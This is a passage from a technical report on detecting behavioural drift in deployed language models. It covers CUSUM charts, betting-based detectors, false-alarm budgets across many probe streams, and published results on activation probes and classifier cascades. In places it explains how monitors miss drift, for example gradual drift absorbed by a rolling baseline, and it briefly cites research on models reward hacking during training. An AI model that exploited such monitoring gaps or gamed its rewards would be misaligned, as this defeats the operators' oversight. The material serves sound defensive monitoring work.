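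A CUSUM detects the 1% drift only slightly sooner than the one-day test from earlier in the report, but it detects a smaller drift much sooner. Repeated daily at the 0.1% level, the one-day test has a run length of 1,000 days and detects the 1% drift in 1.9 days on average. By a standard approximation, a CUSUM with k = 0.25 and h = 13.1 has the same run length and takes 1.8 days. If the prevalence is only 0.5%, the daily test takes about 15 days and the CUSUM about 5. A day happened to be a good window for the larger drift, but with a CUSUM the operator doesn't have to choose a window in advance.

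Drift tends to follow an update, so operators often know when it is most likely. In 1982, Lucas and Crosier proposed giving the CUSUM a head start by beginning it at h/2 instead of 0. In the textbook chapter's two-sided version, this cuts the delay for a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 to 6.35 batches, while the run length falls only from 465 to 430. The gain applies to drift that is present from the restart. An operator who updates the model every few days and restarts the CUSUM each time would see false alarms more often than once every 430 batches on average.

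### The price of a longer run length

In 1971 Lorden proved how fast any such rule can be. Among rules with an average run length of at least γ, the shortest possible worst-case delay grows roughly as

log γ / D

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the distribution after the change from the one before it. This is the average log-likelihood ratio that one observation contributes once the drift has begun. For a normal distribution whose mean shifts by δ standard deviations, D = δ²/2, or 0.5 per batch in the running example. A CUSUM of log-likelihood ratios reaches this rate.

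For a run length of 931 batches, the formula gives a delay of 13.7 batches, but the actual delay is 10.4, so the formula is only a rough guide to the delay itself. It is much better at predicting how the delay grows with the run length. As h rises from 4 to 5 to 6 in SAS Institute's table, the run length grows from 335 to 931 to 2,553 batches, and the delay from 8.4 to 10.4 to 12.4. Each step multiplies the run length by about 2.75 and adds two batches to the delay, which matches the formula's increase of log(2.75)/0.5 = 2.0. Going from one false alarm in three months to one in two and a half years therefore adds only about half a day to the delay.

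Weaker drift takes much longer to detect: halving δ quarters D and so quadruples the delay. If the assumed drift is right, the operator can shorten the delay by about 40% by adding up the log-likelihood ratios of single conversations instead of using the batch average. This raises D from 0.5 to about 0.84 per 10,000 conversations.

These calculations assume an exact baseline. Suppose the baseline is instead estimated from 160,000 conversations, so that its standard error is 0.0025, or a quarter of a batch standard deviation. If the estimate is one standard error too low, clean traffic looks like a permanent shift of 0.25 batch standard deviations. The table gives a run length of 142 batches for that shift, so false alarms come every 14 days instead of every 93.

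They also assume independent batches. If a day's batches share the daily movement of 0.01 from the section on traffic changes, then on about one clean day in six that movement would raise all of them by at least as much as the drift does. The operator should then give the CUSUM one average per day, scaled by the variation between days. The same k and h give about 930 days between false alarms, but the delay grows from one day to about 11.

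### Gradual drift and rolling baselines

Drift can build gradually as a developer releases a series of small updates, each slightly raising the share of affected conversations. Lorden's formula assumes a single jump, but the CUSUM still works for gradual drift, and Maghsoodloo (2013), in *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts*, says the chart's main purpose is to detect gradual shifts. Operators can also calculate run lengths for steady trends, using software such as the package Knoth (2024) describes in *Package 'spc'*.

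Suppose the prevalence in the running example rises evenly from 0 to 1% over 30 days. The CUSUM with k = 0.5 starts to climb on average only after day 15, when the shift passes half a standard deviation, although random variation can push it over the limit earlier. Judging by the run lengths in the table, the alarm would usually come around the middle of the month, but the timing would vary widely. A smaller k makes the alarm come earlier, because the sum starts to climb at a lower prevalence.

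A rolling baseline can prevent this alarm. Suppose the prevalence rises to 1% over a year, and the operator compares each batch with the average of the previous 28 days. That average lags the present by about 14.5 days, during which the prevalence rises by only 0.04 percentage points. The shift in the CUSUM's input therefore stays near 0.04 standard deviations all year, and the average run length falls only from 93 days to about 67. By December, 1,000 conversations a day are affected, but the chart looks much as it did in January. If the baseline were fixed, the batches would by then be a full standard deviation above it.

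Even a sudden drift can go undetected if detection is slow. When batches are independent, the CUSUM detects the drift in one day, when a 28-day baseline has hardly moved. With shared daily movement and one average per day, the drift contributes 0.95 standard deviations on the first day, but this contribution shrinks as drifted days enter the baseline. After about 13 days, it falls below the allowance of 0.5. By then the sum has risen to only about 3 on average, short of the limit of 5, and it starts to fall again, so whether an alarm sounds depends on chance.

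Yet a fixed baseline eventually becomes outdated as the traffic changes. Xie cites work on groups of AI agents that keep learning in use, for which a fixed baseline may be inadequate because they are designed to change. One compromise is to record a new baseline only after the model passes a new behavioural test. The test, as well as the chart, could then catch a series of small harmful changes. Xie recommends suspending the old calibration after an alarm and rebuilding it for the new conditions, while the operator audits the system, falls back to another version or switches off the affected feature.

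### Betting when the score distribution is unknown

The normal model suits averages of 10,000 scores, but it can fail badly for single scores, especially in the tails. A family of newer methods avoids it by treating evidence as the winnings of an imaginary gambler who bets that drift has occurred. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1, and each observation multiplies it:

E_t = E_{t−1}·(1 + λr_t)

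The return r_t must average zero or less when nothing has changed, and the bet λ must be small enough that the wealth never falls below zero. Without drift, the wealth then cannot grow on average, whatever the betting strategy, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With a limit of 20, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5% over the whole life of the monitor, however often the operator checks it.

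That promise is stronger than an average run length, but a single gambler may have lost nearly everything by the time drift begins. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo solved this problem with e-detectors, which add a fresh stake of 1 at every step. If M_t is the total wealth of all the stakes, then

M_t = (1 + M_{t−1})(1 + λr_t)

This is the Shiryaev–Roberts rule with a bet in place of the likelihood ratio. Without drift, the expected total is at most the money paid in, so raising an alarm when M_t ≥ 1/α gives an average run length of at least 1/α. Tracking the largest single stake instead of the total gives a CUSUM version.

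Conformal test martingales build a fair bet from the ranks of the scores. For each new score, the monitor calculates the share of all scores so far that are at least as high, breaking ties at random. If the order of the scores carries no information, these shares are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the scores. A gambler can then bet that the shares will be small, for example by multiplying their wealth by 1.5 minus each share, a factor that averages 1 when the shares are uniform. Daily cycles break the assumption that order carries no information. Later scores are also ranked against drifted ones, so a change soon after the start can come to look normal.

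Both approaches usually fix in advance what the gambler bets on. A probe does this too, since it can detect only changes along its own direction. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, let the gambler revise the bet as data arrives. At each step, their method looks back over the stream, estimates when a change might have occurred and trains a classifier to separate the observations before that date from those after it. The classifier, f_t, then scores the next observation X_t. Since nobody knows its true average on unchanged data, they estimate this from m calibration examples Z_i collected before monitoring begins:

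r_t = f_t(X_t) − (1/m)·Σf_t(Z_i)

In the experiments, λ is 0.5. If the classifier gives a new text a score of 0.8 and the calibration texts average 0.5, the method adds 1 to the total wealth and multiplies the result by 1.15.

Zhou and colleagues prove that the average run length is at least 1/α in the limit as m grows, and they call the method an asymptotic e-detector. Their proof assumes that the observations are independent and have the same distribution until the change, and that the calibration set comes from that distribution and is independent of the stream. The classifier must have bounded outputs, belong to a class that isn't too flexible, and learn only from earlier observations in the stream, never from the calibration set. A further technical condition rules out erratic alarm times.

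The theorem gives no minimum for m, so Zhou and colleagues simulated unchanged streams with 10, 30, 100 and 1,000 calibration examples. The average run length was above its target in every setting except the one that combined 10 calibration examples with the longest target, 10,000 observations. They therefore used 30 calibration examples in all their experiments.

They tested the method on three kinds of data:

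- restaurant reviews, in which the share that mentioned ambience rose from 52% to 88%;
- photographs of seabirds, in which the share with yellow bills rose from 17% to 64%, or the share with white crowns from 30% to 95%;
- clinicians' edits to notes drafted by an AI scribe, from the 60 days before and after the vendor updated its model.

Some versions of the method learned from embeddings. Another asked a language model to propose yes-or-no questions whose answers seemed to be changing, such as whether a review mentions the atmosphere. The question-based version was the fastest on the reviews, and an average of the two approaches was the fastest on the birds. On the clinical notes, the average and the embedding version did best, perhaps because the update changed the whole structure of the drafts. The adaptive monitors were generally faster than the fixed ones, although for yellow bills a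 well-chosen fixed direction was about as fast as two of the adaptive monitors.

For the reviews, Zhou and colleagues built a fixed monitor from a text description of the true change. It was still slow to raise an alarm because the description didn't translate into a good direction in the embedding space. A probe for a named trait could fail in the same way if the drift's direction differs somewhat from the probe's.

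The experiments provide little evidence about weak drift, since the features changed on purpose rose by 36 to 65 percentage points. In the running example, the bet should be much smaller. The logarithm of the wealth grows on average by about λμ − λ²σ²/2 per observation, where μ is the mean return and σ its standard deviation. If the return is the probe score itself, measured in standard deviations, μ is 0.01 and σ is 1, so any λ above 0.02 loses money even during drift. If the operator maps scores from −4 to 4 onto the range from 0 to 1, the λ of 0.5 corresponds to 0.0625, about three times that limit. At the best value, 0.01, the logarithm grows by 0.00005 per conversation, or 0.5 per batch, the same rate as the CUSUM. Betting can therefore match the CUSUM's speed in principle, but only if the operator knows roughly how large the drift will be or adapts the bet.

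A set of 30 conversations would also be far too small here. The average of 30 scores has a standard error of 0.18, which is 18 times the shift the operator wants to detect. The guarantee doesn't rule out this problem, because it averages over all the calibration sets an operator might have drawn, and each operator has only one set. Some sets give very long runs and others give short ones.

For a single probe chosen in advance, Zhou and colleagues' comments suggest using the simpler method, a Shiryaev–Roberts rule on conformal ranks. They left out versions of their detector with a fixed scoring function because these are generally more conservative than that rule. Their detector is more appealing when the operator doesn't know what to look for. The scores of several probes could then replace the embeddings, and the classifier could learn from the stream which combination has changed. Nobody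 seems to have tried this on live traffic.

### Betting on two models and the same prompts

Betting can also make the paired comparison on reference prompts sequential. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, give each prompt to a baseline model and a current one, and score both answers for some behaviour on a scale from 0 to 1. Call the scores b and b′. Each prompt then multiplies the wealth by

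(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′))/exp(ε)

Here φ is a small neural network, trained on the earlier prompts to make the wealth grow as fast as possible if the models differ. Its outputs stay between −1/2 and 1/2, which keeps the wealth positive. The test reports a change when the wealth reaches 1/α.

The tolerance ε sets how large a difference the auditor accepts. Richter and colleagues measure the difference as the largest gap between the two models' average scores that any network φ in the permitted class can produce. With ε = 0, the auditor tests for any difference. With a larger ε, dividing by exp(ε) slightly reduces the gambler's wealth on every prompt, so the wealth grows only if the models differ by more than the tolerance.

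For the strict test, they removed the safety training from three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and kept ten altered versions of each. A commercial classifier scored the toxicity of the answers. On Llama 3 8B, with α = 5% and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time. It needed fewer prompts to detect more toxic versions. When both sets of answers came from the same model with different random seeds, the false positive rate stayed below 5%.

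They also fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of ordinary tasks and found that average toxicity rose. One version became more toxic than a model that other developers had deliberately trained to refuse less. To choose the tolerance, they measured how far the original model moved when they changed only its sampling settings, which gave ε = 0.0038. At that level, the test detected all five fine-tuned versions in every run. When they raised ε to a model's true distance, the false-positive rate should have been at most 5%, but in two cases, 3 of 24 runs for one version gave an alarm. Chance could explain this, since a true rate of 5% would produce three or more false alarms in 24 runs about 11.6% of the time.

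An operator could replace the toxicity classifier with a probe whose scores are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The tolerance ε would then be especially useful, because harmless training also shifts internal readings. The operator could set ε to the distance that a known harmless update produces, so that only larger changes raise an alarm. The test would miss a harmful change smaller than that, as would any test that measures only the size of a change.

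The test compares one pair of versions and doesn't monitor live traffic continuously. Its 5% limit on false alarms applies to each pair, so an operator who runs it after each of 20 harmless updates should expect up to one false alarm on average. Richter and colleagues also say it isn't designed to detect backdoors and other isolated changes.

### A CUSUM that failed on other models

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) gives a reason for caution about thresholds. Şenol built 100-turn conversations in which a model tracks something like a budget or a warehouse and answers a question at every turn. When the models received the full transcript, their accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. When they received a correct summary of the current state instead, their accuracy was 52 to 59 percentage points higher on average.

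He used the conversations with summaries as a stable background and made the questions harder at planned turns. Using GPT-4o-mini, he developed a CUSUM rule for average accuracy over the last 20 turns, then applied it unchanged to two other models. It detected 6 of 18 changes within 33 turns on Llama 3 70B, and only 1 of 18 on Gemma 3 12B. A simpler rule for logical coherence, which doesn't require correct answers, signalled in 11 of the 18 conversations with a change on Llama and 16 of 18 on Gemma. But it also signalled in 6 of the 12 conversations without a change on Llama and 3 of 12 on Gemma.

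The rule failed partly because it couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40, and some of the changes began at turn 34. It needed 20 turns to fill its window and then ignored the next 20 averages. Şenol later removed the window and compared each turn with the first 30. The new rule detected changes in accuracy in 14 of 18 conversations on Llama and 15 of 18 on Gemma. But the threshold still didn't transfer between models. It had caused no false alarms in the 12 stable conversations on GPT-4o-mini and then caused 3 on Llama.

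Short streams explain much of the rest. In Şenol's simulations, accuracy had to fall by about 50 percentage points for a monitor on one 100-turn conversation to detect the change 80% of the time. The planned changes lowered accuracy by 10 to 30 points. Pooling six conversations at each turn reduced the detectable fall to 20 points, and pooling 18 reduced it to 10, roughly matching the square-root law's predictions of about 20 and 12.

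None of his scores came from activation probes. Measuring accuracy requires known answers, and the changes he planned were in question difficulty within a conversation, while the models' weights stayed the same. His results therefore don't show how a CUSUM would perform on months of probe scores from thousands of users. But they support Nghiem and colleagues' finding for internal readings that a threshold chosen on one model can fail on another.

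The conversations with full transcripts show two further ways a monitor can fail. First, accuracy collapsed within the first 20 turns, before the monitor had a clean baseline, so the collapse became part of the baseline. Second, some quality scores rose as accuracy fell, so a one-sided alarm for falling quality would not have fired. On GPT-4o-mini, the similarity score for repeated answers to the same question rose from 0.94 to 0.98 while accuracy fell from 61% to 8%.

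Pooled streams gave better results, but there were too few of these streams to estimate the false-alarm rate well. A CUSUM on the accuracy of six conversations at a time detected all three kinds of planned change on both Llama and Gemma. Each model had only two stable pooled streams for checking false alarms, and one of Gemma's raised a false alarm. Şenol notes that even two streams without an alarm would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 78%.

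The running example has the same difficulty on a larger scale. To be 95% confident that false alarms come no more often than every 93 days, an operator would need about 280 clean days without an alarm. Replaying old clean batches in random order gives an answer sooner, but shuffling removes the daily cycles that cause many false alarms. Replaying whole weeks in random order keeps those cycles but still can't reproduce an event that never occurred during the baseline.

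## How many false alarms can a team afford, and across how many streams?

A monitoring team budgets time separately for false positives and false alarms. False positives occur every day and take up the time of the people who read flagged conversations. False alarms are much rarer, but each one can occupy several people while they work out whether the model has changed.

In the running example, the threshold of 2.33 produces about 1,000 flags on a clean day. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each (another invented figure), that is 83 hours of reading a day. If the team can read only 50 conversations, a random 50 of the flags after the drift begins would contain about 4 affected ones. If the team raises the threshold to 3.29, the probe flags about 50 unaffected conversations and 11 affected ones, and a random 50 of those would contain about 9 affected ones.

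Neither choice affects a CUSUM on the average score, which uses all 100,000 scores whether or not anyone reads the conversations. The team can therefore cut its reading to 50 conversations a day without slowing the stream alarm.

### What published probes achieve at a stated false-positive rate

The false-positive rate determines how many flagged conversations a team must read, and it depends on which harmless conversations the probe sees. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Their results informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini. They chose thresholds by giving false positives on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks and 25 times the weight of false positives on harmless security questions.

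Their selected probe passes each activation through a small neural network, takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest. The next table compares it with a linear probe that averages over all tokens, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model prompted to do the same job.

| Test set | Selected probe | Linear probe, mean | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests flagged | 0.7% | 1.05% | 0.3% |
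| Harmless security questions flagged | 6.7% | 11.4% | 14.1% |
| Harmless multi-turn security chats flagged | 11.5% | 8.2% | 19.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 26% | 63% | 14% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 3.0% | 99.1% | 6.1% |

Averaging dilutes short attacks so much that the linear probe misses nearly all of them in long prompts. The selected probe catches far more of them, but its false-positive rate is about ten times higher on harmless security questions than on ordinary requests. If 1% of the running example's traffic switched from ordinary coding to harmless security questions, this probe would produce about 60 more flags a day.

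A cascade reduces how much a team has to read by putting a more expensive classifier behind the probe. Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds. The system clears prompts that score below the lower one, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify. When about 8% of prompts went to Flash, the cascade had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. They also report a cascade that beat Flash at roughly one-fiftieth of its inference cost. Most of the error bars overlap, so the cost saving is better established than the accuracy gain.

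Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic had earlier tried linear probes as a first stage. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* found that these probes performed as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the model being monitored. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) summarises the later production system, whose probe screens all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a second stage. The complete system refuses 0.05% of production traffic, down from 0.38% in an earlier version. At 100,000 conversations a day, it would send about 5,500 to the second stage and refuse 50, few enough for people to check.

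The number of conversations that a cascade's first stage escalates is also a good statistic for detecting drift. If the running example's probe escalated 5.5% of unaffected conversations, the drift would add about 220 to a daily count of 5,500. The standard deviation of that count is about 72, so z is 3.05, almost as high as for the mean of all the scores. Any operator who runs a cascade already has this count and can chart it.

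Even with a larger classifier, most flags can still be false when the cases it looks for are rare. At a false-positive rate of 1%, McKenzie and colleagues found that a prompted 70-billion-parameter Llama model caught about 55% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 43% for their best probe. If 1% of conversations were high-stakes, 36% of the Llama model's flags would be correct, compared with 30% of the probe's. McKenzie and colleagues consider probes better suited to filtering than to making the final decision.

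### Comparing a probe with the model's own refusals

Operators can also count how often the model refuses, which requires no probe. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) compared activation monitors with this baseline in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*. They tested 15 open models on 2,248 requests, reworded so that harmful ones looked innocent and harmless ones looked suspicious. For each model, they set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as the model itself refused, which gave a median false-positive rate of 4.5%.

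At that rate, the models refused 32% of the harmful prompts. A linear probe trained on 2,000 examples of each class caught 31% when applied at the last token of the user's request. Latent Guard, a published monitor that measures whether an activation is closer to the average for harmful or for harmless prompts, caught 23% at the same position and 44% when Mishra and colleagues moved it to the last token before the reply.

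That last result is due in large part to how refusals were recorded. A search for standard phrases in each reply missed refusals worded differently. In an audit of 135 harmful prompts that this search counted as answered, only 13 replies gave harmful help. The monitor's scores also tracked whether each model itself refused, even when the other models did the opposite. This is a weakness when checking single requests, because the score falls as the model becomes less reluctant to answer.

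The same property may be useful for detecting drift. If an update made a model more willing to help with harmful requests, scores taken just before the reply should fall, while scores taken at the end of the request should depend mainly on what users ask. If only the pre-reply scores fell, that would suggest a change in the model rather than the traffic. Mishra and colleagues compared different models but didn't follow any model through updates, so this use is untested. The pre-reply scores would also overlap heavily with a simple count of refusals, which every operator should chart first.

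The experiment also shows that a false-positive rate is hard to interpret without knowing which prompts it was measured on. Mishra and colleagues set the threshold using harmless requests that contained alarming words. At that threshold, the linear probe flagged 59% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak (an attempt to talk a model out of its safeguards), while the models themselves refused 4% of them.

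### When nobody can read the flags

For some uses, even a very low false-positive rate flags more transcripts than people can read. The interpretability company Goodfire builds probes for reward hacking, in which a model finds a shortcut that earns its training reward without doing the task. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) mentions a recent Anthropic investigation of security incidents that covered 481 million transcripts. If nearly all of these were innocent, a probe with a 1% false-positive rate would flag about 4.8 million of them. At five minutes each, one person would need about 200 working years to read them.

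The base rate was much higher in Goodfire's own tests, where it found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts across three open models and three agent benchmarks. Goodfire proposes pausing training runs while the cheating is under way. An automatic response makes sense when cheating is that common, because most flags are right even with a weak probe, but in ordinary traffic it would mostly interrupt innocent users.

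### From a stream budget to a threshold

For stream alarms, the team can start by deciding how many pointless investigations it will accept. Suppose it runs 100 probes on all of the running example's traffic, each with its own CUSUM at k = 0.5 and h = 5. Each CUSUM raises a false alarm about every 93 days, so together they raise about one a day, and the team would soon stop investigating.

To get one false alarm a quarter from the whole set, each stream needs an average run length of 100 × 91 days, or about 9,100 days. This is 25 years, longer than anyone will run the monitor, but the run length here is only a way of expressing a small daily risk. A standard approximation for this CUSUM gives

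average run length ≈ 2(e^(h + 1.166) − h − 2.166) batches

The operator solves this for h. The next table shows the result for different numbers of streams, with the same invented traffic and the same drift of one batch standard deviation in one stream.

| Streams | Run length each stream needs | Limit h | Delay in batches | Delay in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91 days | 5.0 | 10.3 | 1.0 |
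| 10 | 910 days | 7.3 | 14.9 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 9,100 days | 9.6 | 19.5 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 91,000 days | 11.9 | 24.1 | 2.4 |

Each tenfold increase in streams adds 4.6 batches to the delay, because false alarms become exponentially rarer as the threshold h rises, while a drifting stream's statistic climbs towards h at a steady rate. By Lorden's formula, N streams add about (log N)/D batches to the delay, where D is the evidence from one batch.

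The added delay is the logarithm divided by D, so it can be long when D is small. For drift a quarter as strong, D falls from 0.5 to 0.031 per batch, and going from 1 stream to 100 adds nearly 15 days even with a CUSUM tuned for that drift. Shared daily movement also lengthens the added delay. With one average a day, as in the example with swings of 0.01, a limit of 5 gives each stream 930 days between false alarms. Reaching the target of 9,100 days requires a limit of about 7.3, which raises the delay from about 11 days to about 16.

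The operator can divide the false-alarm budget unequally. If they consider one probe on all traffic the most important, that stream can have half the false alarms and the other 99 can share the rest. Its limit is then about 5.7, and it detects drift in 11.6 batches instead of 19.5. The other streams need a limit of 10.2 and detect drift in 20.8 batches, slightly later than with equal shares.

But high limits need better baselines. At h = 9.6, the earlier stream whose baseline, from 160,000 conversations, is one standard error too low has a run length of about 166 days, not 9,100. If 100 streams have independent baseline errors of that typical size, about 16 baselines will be at least this far too low, and those streams alone will cause a false alarm at least every ten days or so. While raising h further would leave the baseline error in place, estimating the baseline from a hundred times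 as many conversations would bring such a stream's run length back to about 5,900 days.

### How many alarms should be real?

A team could instead ask what share of its investigations will find real drift. Suppose one of the 100 streams drifts once a year. With h = 5, the team would get about 390 false alarms and one real one each year. With h = 9.6, it would get four false alarms, so one investigation in five would find real drift. Cutting false alarms to one a year would make half of the alarms real and add only 2.8 batches, or about seven hours, to the delay.

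This share is one minus the false discovery rate, which statisticians can control for tests that arrive one after another. In alpha-investing, which Foster and Stine introduced in 2008, the tester starts with an allowance of permitted error. Each test uses some of the allowance, and each discovery restores some. A run of discoveries therefore lets the tester keep using a lenient significance level, whereas a fixed allowance would require a stricter level with every test.

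False discovery rate control suits a set of tests run after each update better than an endless stream. An operator who compares 100 trait readings on reference prompts after every update gets 100 p-values each time, and a truly harmful update may produce many discoveries. In an endless stream, the significance levels shrink over time and rise again only after a discovery, so a monitor that rarely finds drift eventually can hardly detect anything.

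The number of false alarms per quarter makes a better primary budget than the false discovery rate. A CUSUM with a finite average run length will eventually raise a false alarm on any clean stream. If the model never drifts, every alarm is false, so the false discovery rate over the monitor's life is 100% whatever the limit. To budget by false discovery rate, the operator therefore has to state the period and assume how often drift occurs, an assumption that a budget of false alarms per quarter doesn't require.

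The team can also apply the cascade to alarms, using an automated test to choose which ones to investigate. With h = 7, the 100 streams produce about one false alarm a week, and the team detects the drift in 14 batches instead of 19.5. After each alarm, the operator could run the 21,000 reference prompts from the earlier example through the current model and the last approved one. This would dismiss most false alarms without human work, but it would also dismiss any real drift that the prompts don't reveal, so the team might still investigate streams with recurring alarms.

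### Streams that move together

Probes on the same traffic score the same conversations, so their errors will often be correlated. This doesn't change the average number of false alarms, because the total average is the sum of the streams' averages even when the streams are correlated. One hundred streams, each with a run length of 93 days, give about one false alarm a day.

Correlation between probes changes when false alarms occur. If all 100 probes were copies of one another, all 100 alarms would sound together about once every 93 days, and the team would have one event to investigate. Real sets of probes fall somewhere between identical and independent. The seven trait readings in Nghiem and colleagues' work moved mostly along one axis, so probes for related traits may well respond together to an update.

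Dividing the error budget by the number of streams is called the Bonferroni correction. It keeps the average number of false alarms within the budget however the streams depend on each other, but it sets the limits too high if the team counts simultaneous alarms as one event. If the 100 probes behaved like ten independent groups of copies, a limit of 7.3 would be enough, and using 9.6 instead would delay detection by less than half a day.

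An operator can measure the dependence between streams by replaying clean weeks through all of them at once and recording how often at least one alarm sounds. Every stream should replay the same week, because shuffling each stream separately would destroy the dependence.

Simultaneous alarms can also seem like stronger evidence than they are. If a school holiday changes the traffic mix, twenty probes may cross their limits on the same day, but their alarms aren't independent because all twenty probes measure the same traffic.

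### Pooling traffic or splitting it

Dividing the traffic also creates streams. If the operator splits the 100,000 daily conversations into 20 equal segments, for example by language or customer type, each segment has 5,000 conversations and its daily average has a standard error of 0.014.

If all 1,000 affected conversations fall in one segment, 20% of that segment is affected. Its average rises by 0.2, which gives a z of about 14, or √20 times the 3.2 for the pooled traffic. If the drift is spread evenly across segments, each segment's average rises by only 0.01 and its z is 0.7, which is the pooled z divided by √20.

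To keep the chance of a false alarm on one day at 0.1% across 20 segments, the operator must also raise the threshold on z from 3.09 to 3.89, because the Bonferroni correction limits each segment to 0.005%. The next table gives the chance of detecting the drift in one day, by the number of segments that share it equally. The last column uses the sum of the squares of all 20 z values. All figures are illustrative.

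| Segments with drift | z in each of them | Pooled average | Highest segment | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.1 | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 7.1 | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 2.8 | 53% | 54% | 86% |
| 10 | 1.4 | 53% | 6% | 29% |
| 20 | 0.7 | 53% | 1% | 6% |

Watching the highest segment is better than pooling if drift is confined to fewer than about five of the 20 segments. An operator who doesn't know how drift will spread can do both, to guard against drift that either method alone could miss. Splitting the 0.1% false-alarm rate equally between the pooled average and the segments lowers the pooled test's chance of detection only from 53% to 45%, and drift confined to one or two segments is still almost certain to cause an alarm.

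Finer segments make the contrast between affected and normal traffic larger. In the earlier example with 1,000 customers, the affected customer's average was 10 standard errors above normal, well over the Bonferroni limit of 4.75. But every segment needs its own baseline, and a customer with 100 conversations a day takes 1,000 days to produce the 100,000 scores that the whole service produces in one day. The operator also has to choose the segments before the drift occurs, and a split by language won't help if the model has changed only for questions about the sea.

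### Combining many streams

The sum of squares did best at five segments because it combines evidence from several streams without averaging in their full noise. Sequential methods apply the same idea when the date the change starts is unknown. *Efficient scalable schemes for monitoring a large number of data streams* (Mei, 2010) proposes running a CUSUM on each stream and raising an alarm when their sum exceeds a limit. The rule needs little memory, works without guessing which streams will change, and allows them to change at different times.

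However, every clean stream adds noise to the sum. In the running example, a clean CUSUM with k = 0.5 averages about 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.9. The sum of 100 independent clean CUSUMs therefore averages about 50, with a standard deviation of about 9. If one stream's CUSUM reaches 9.6, which is enough to trigger an alarm on its own, it raises the sum by only about one standard deviation. Mei's rule is more useful when a fair number of streams drift a little.

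Xie and Siegmund (2013), in *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection*, reduced the noise by assuming that only a share p₀ of the streams has changed. For each possible starting date, they compute how far each stream has since risen above its baseline, in standard errors. Call this U, and replace negative values with 0. The statistic is the sum over all streams of

log(1 − p₀ + p₀·e^(U²/2))

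and the alarm sounds when its maximum over the starting dates exceeds a limit.

This resembles the log-likelihood ratio for single conversations, with streams in place of conversations. At p₀ = 5%, a stream with U = 1 adds 0.03, one with U = 3 adds 1.7 and one with U = 5 adds 9.5. Clean streams routinely produce small excesses, but these add little to the total. With p₀ = 1, the formula becomes half the sum of the squared positive excesses, which suits drift that affects every stream.

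The plain pooled average detects drift spread evenly over all 20 segments better than any of these rules, because they also allow for other patterns of drift. A team could reasonably keep the pooled CUSUM as a separate stream and use the Xie–Siegmund rule for the segments. These methods were designed for sensors with independent errors, so the team would again need to use replayed traffic to set limits for correlated probe streams.

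### Doctors and hospitals as parallel streams

British health statisticians have faced this problem with far higher stakes. Harold Shipman, a family doctor near Manchester, was convicted in 2000 of murdering 15 patients, and a public inquiry later concluded that he had killed about 215 over more than two decades. Many of his victims were elderly, so a single death certificate was very weak evidence against him, but the long record of deaths was much stronger evidence.

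*Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003) compared the deaths among Shipman's patients with the number expected for patients of their age and sex. The test adds up the evidence for a doubled death rate. It would have raised an alarm in the mid-1980s, more than ten years before Shipman's arrest.

An invented doctor shows how such evidence grows. Suppose we expect 10 deaths a year among his patients and 20 occur. The log-likelihood ratio for a doubled rate is

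(observed deaths × log 2) − expected deaths

Each death adds only 0.69 to the total. After one year the total is 3.9, which makes a doubled death rate about 48 times as well supported as a normal one. After three years the factor is above 100,000. Watching 30,000 doctors instead of one raises the limit by log 30,000, or 10.3, which takes about 2.7 more years to reach at 3.9 a year. The delay still grows only with the logarithm of the number of doctors, but here each year of delay means ten more deaths.

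Aylin, Best and colleagues (2003), in *Following Shipman*, tried CUSUM charts on about a thousand family doctors. They allowed for ordinary differences in death rates between doctors, since many harmless practices would otherwise look suspicious. Shipman's chart still gave an alarm, but so did some other doctors' charts. Mohammed and colleagues (2004) investigated two flagged doctors in the West Midlands and traced their excess deaths to patients in nursing homes. The alarms came from an unusual mix of patients, the equivalent of an unusual traffic mix, and no threshold on the number of deaths could have distinguished that from murder.

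Imperial College London has run a larger system of this kind since 2007. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* describes its monthly CUSUM alerts, which cover 122 diagnoses and procedures at every acute non-specialist hospital trust in England. Each trust runs one or more hospitals. Assuming there are about 140 trusts, the system monitors about 17,000 streams. Even if each stream gave a false alarm only once a century, there would be about 170 false alarms a year.

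The system helped trigger the first investigation of Stafford Hospital, where inquiries found severe failings in emergency care. Companies sell hospitals similar tools, but *National hospital mortality surveillance system* found no published work on what hospitals do in response to them. Imperial's staff assess each alert before they write to the hospital, so the human work grows with the number of alerts, even if adding another chart takes little computation.

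## After an alarm, how much of the traffic is affected?

When a CUSUM crosses its limit, the average score has probably risen, but the operator still doesn't know how many conversations are affected or how much harm they do. In the running example, an average that is 0.01 too high could come from a prevalence of 1% with a separation of 1, a prevalence of 0.33% with a separation of 3, or a harmless shift of 0.01 in every score. Even an operator who knew the exact prevalence wouldn't know how much harm was done, because 1,000 affected conversations a day could contain mild flattery or instructions for making a weapon.

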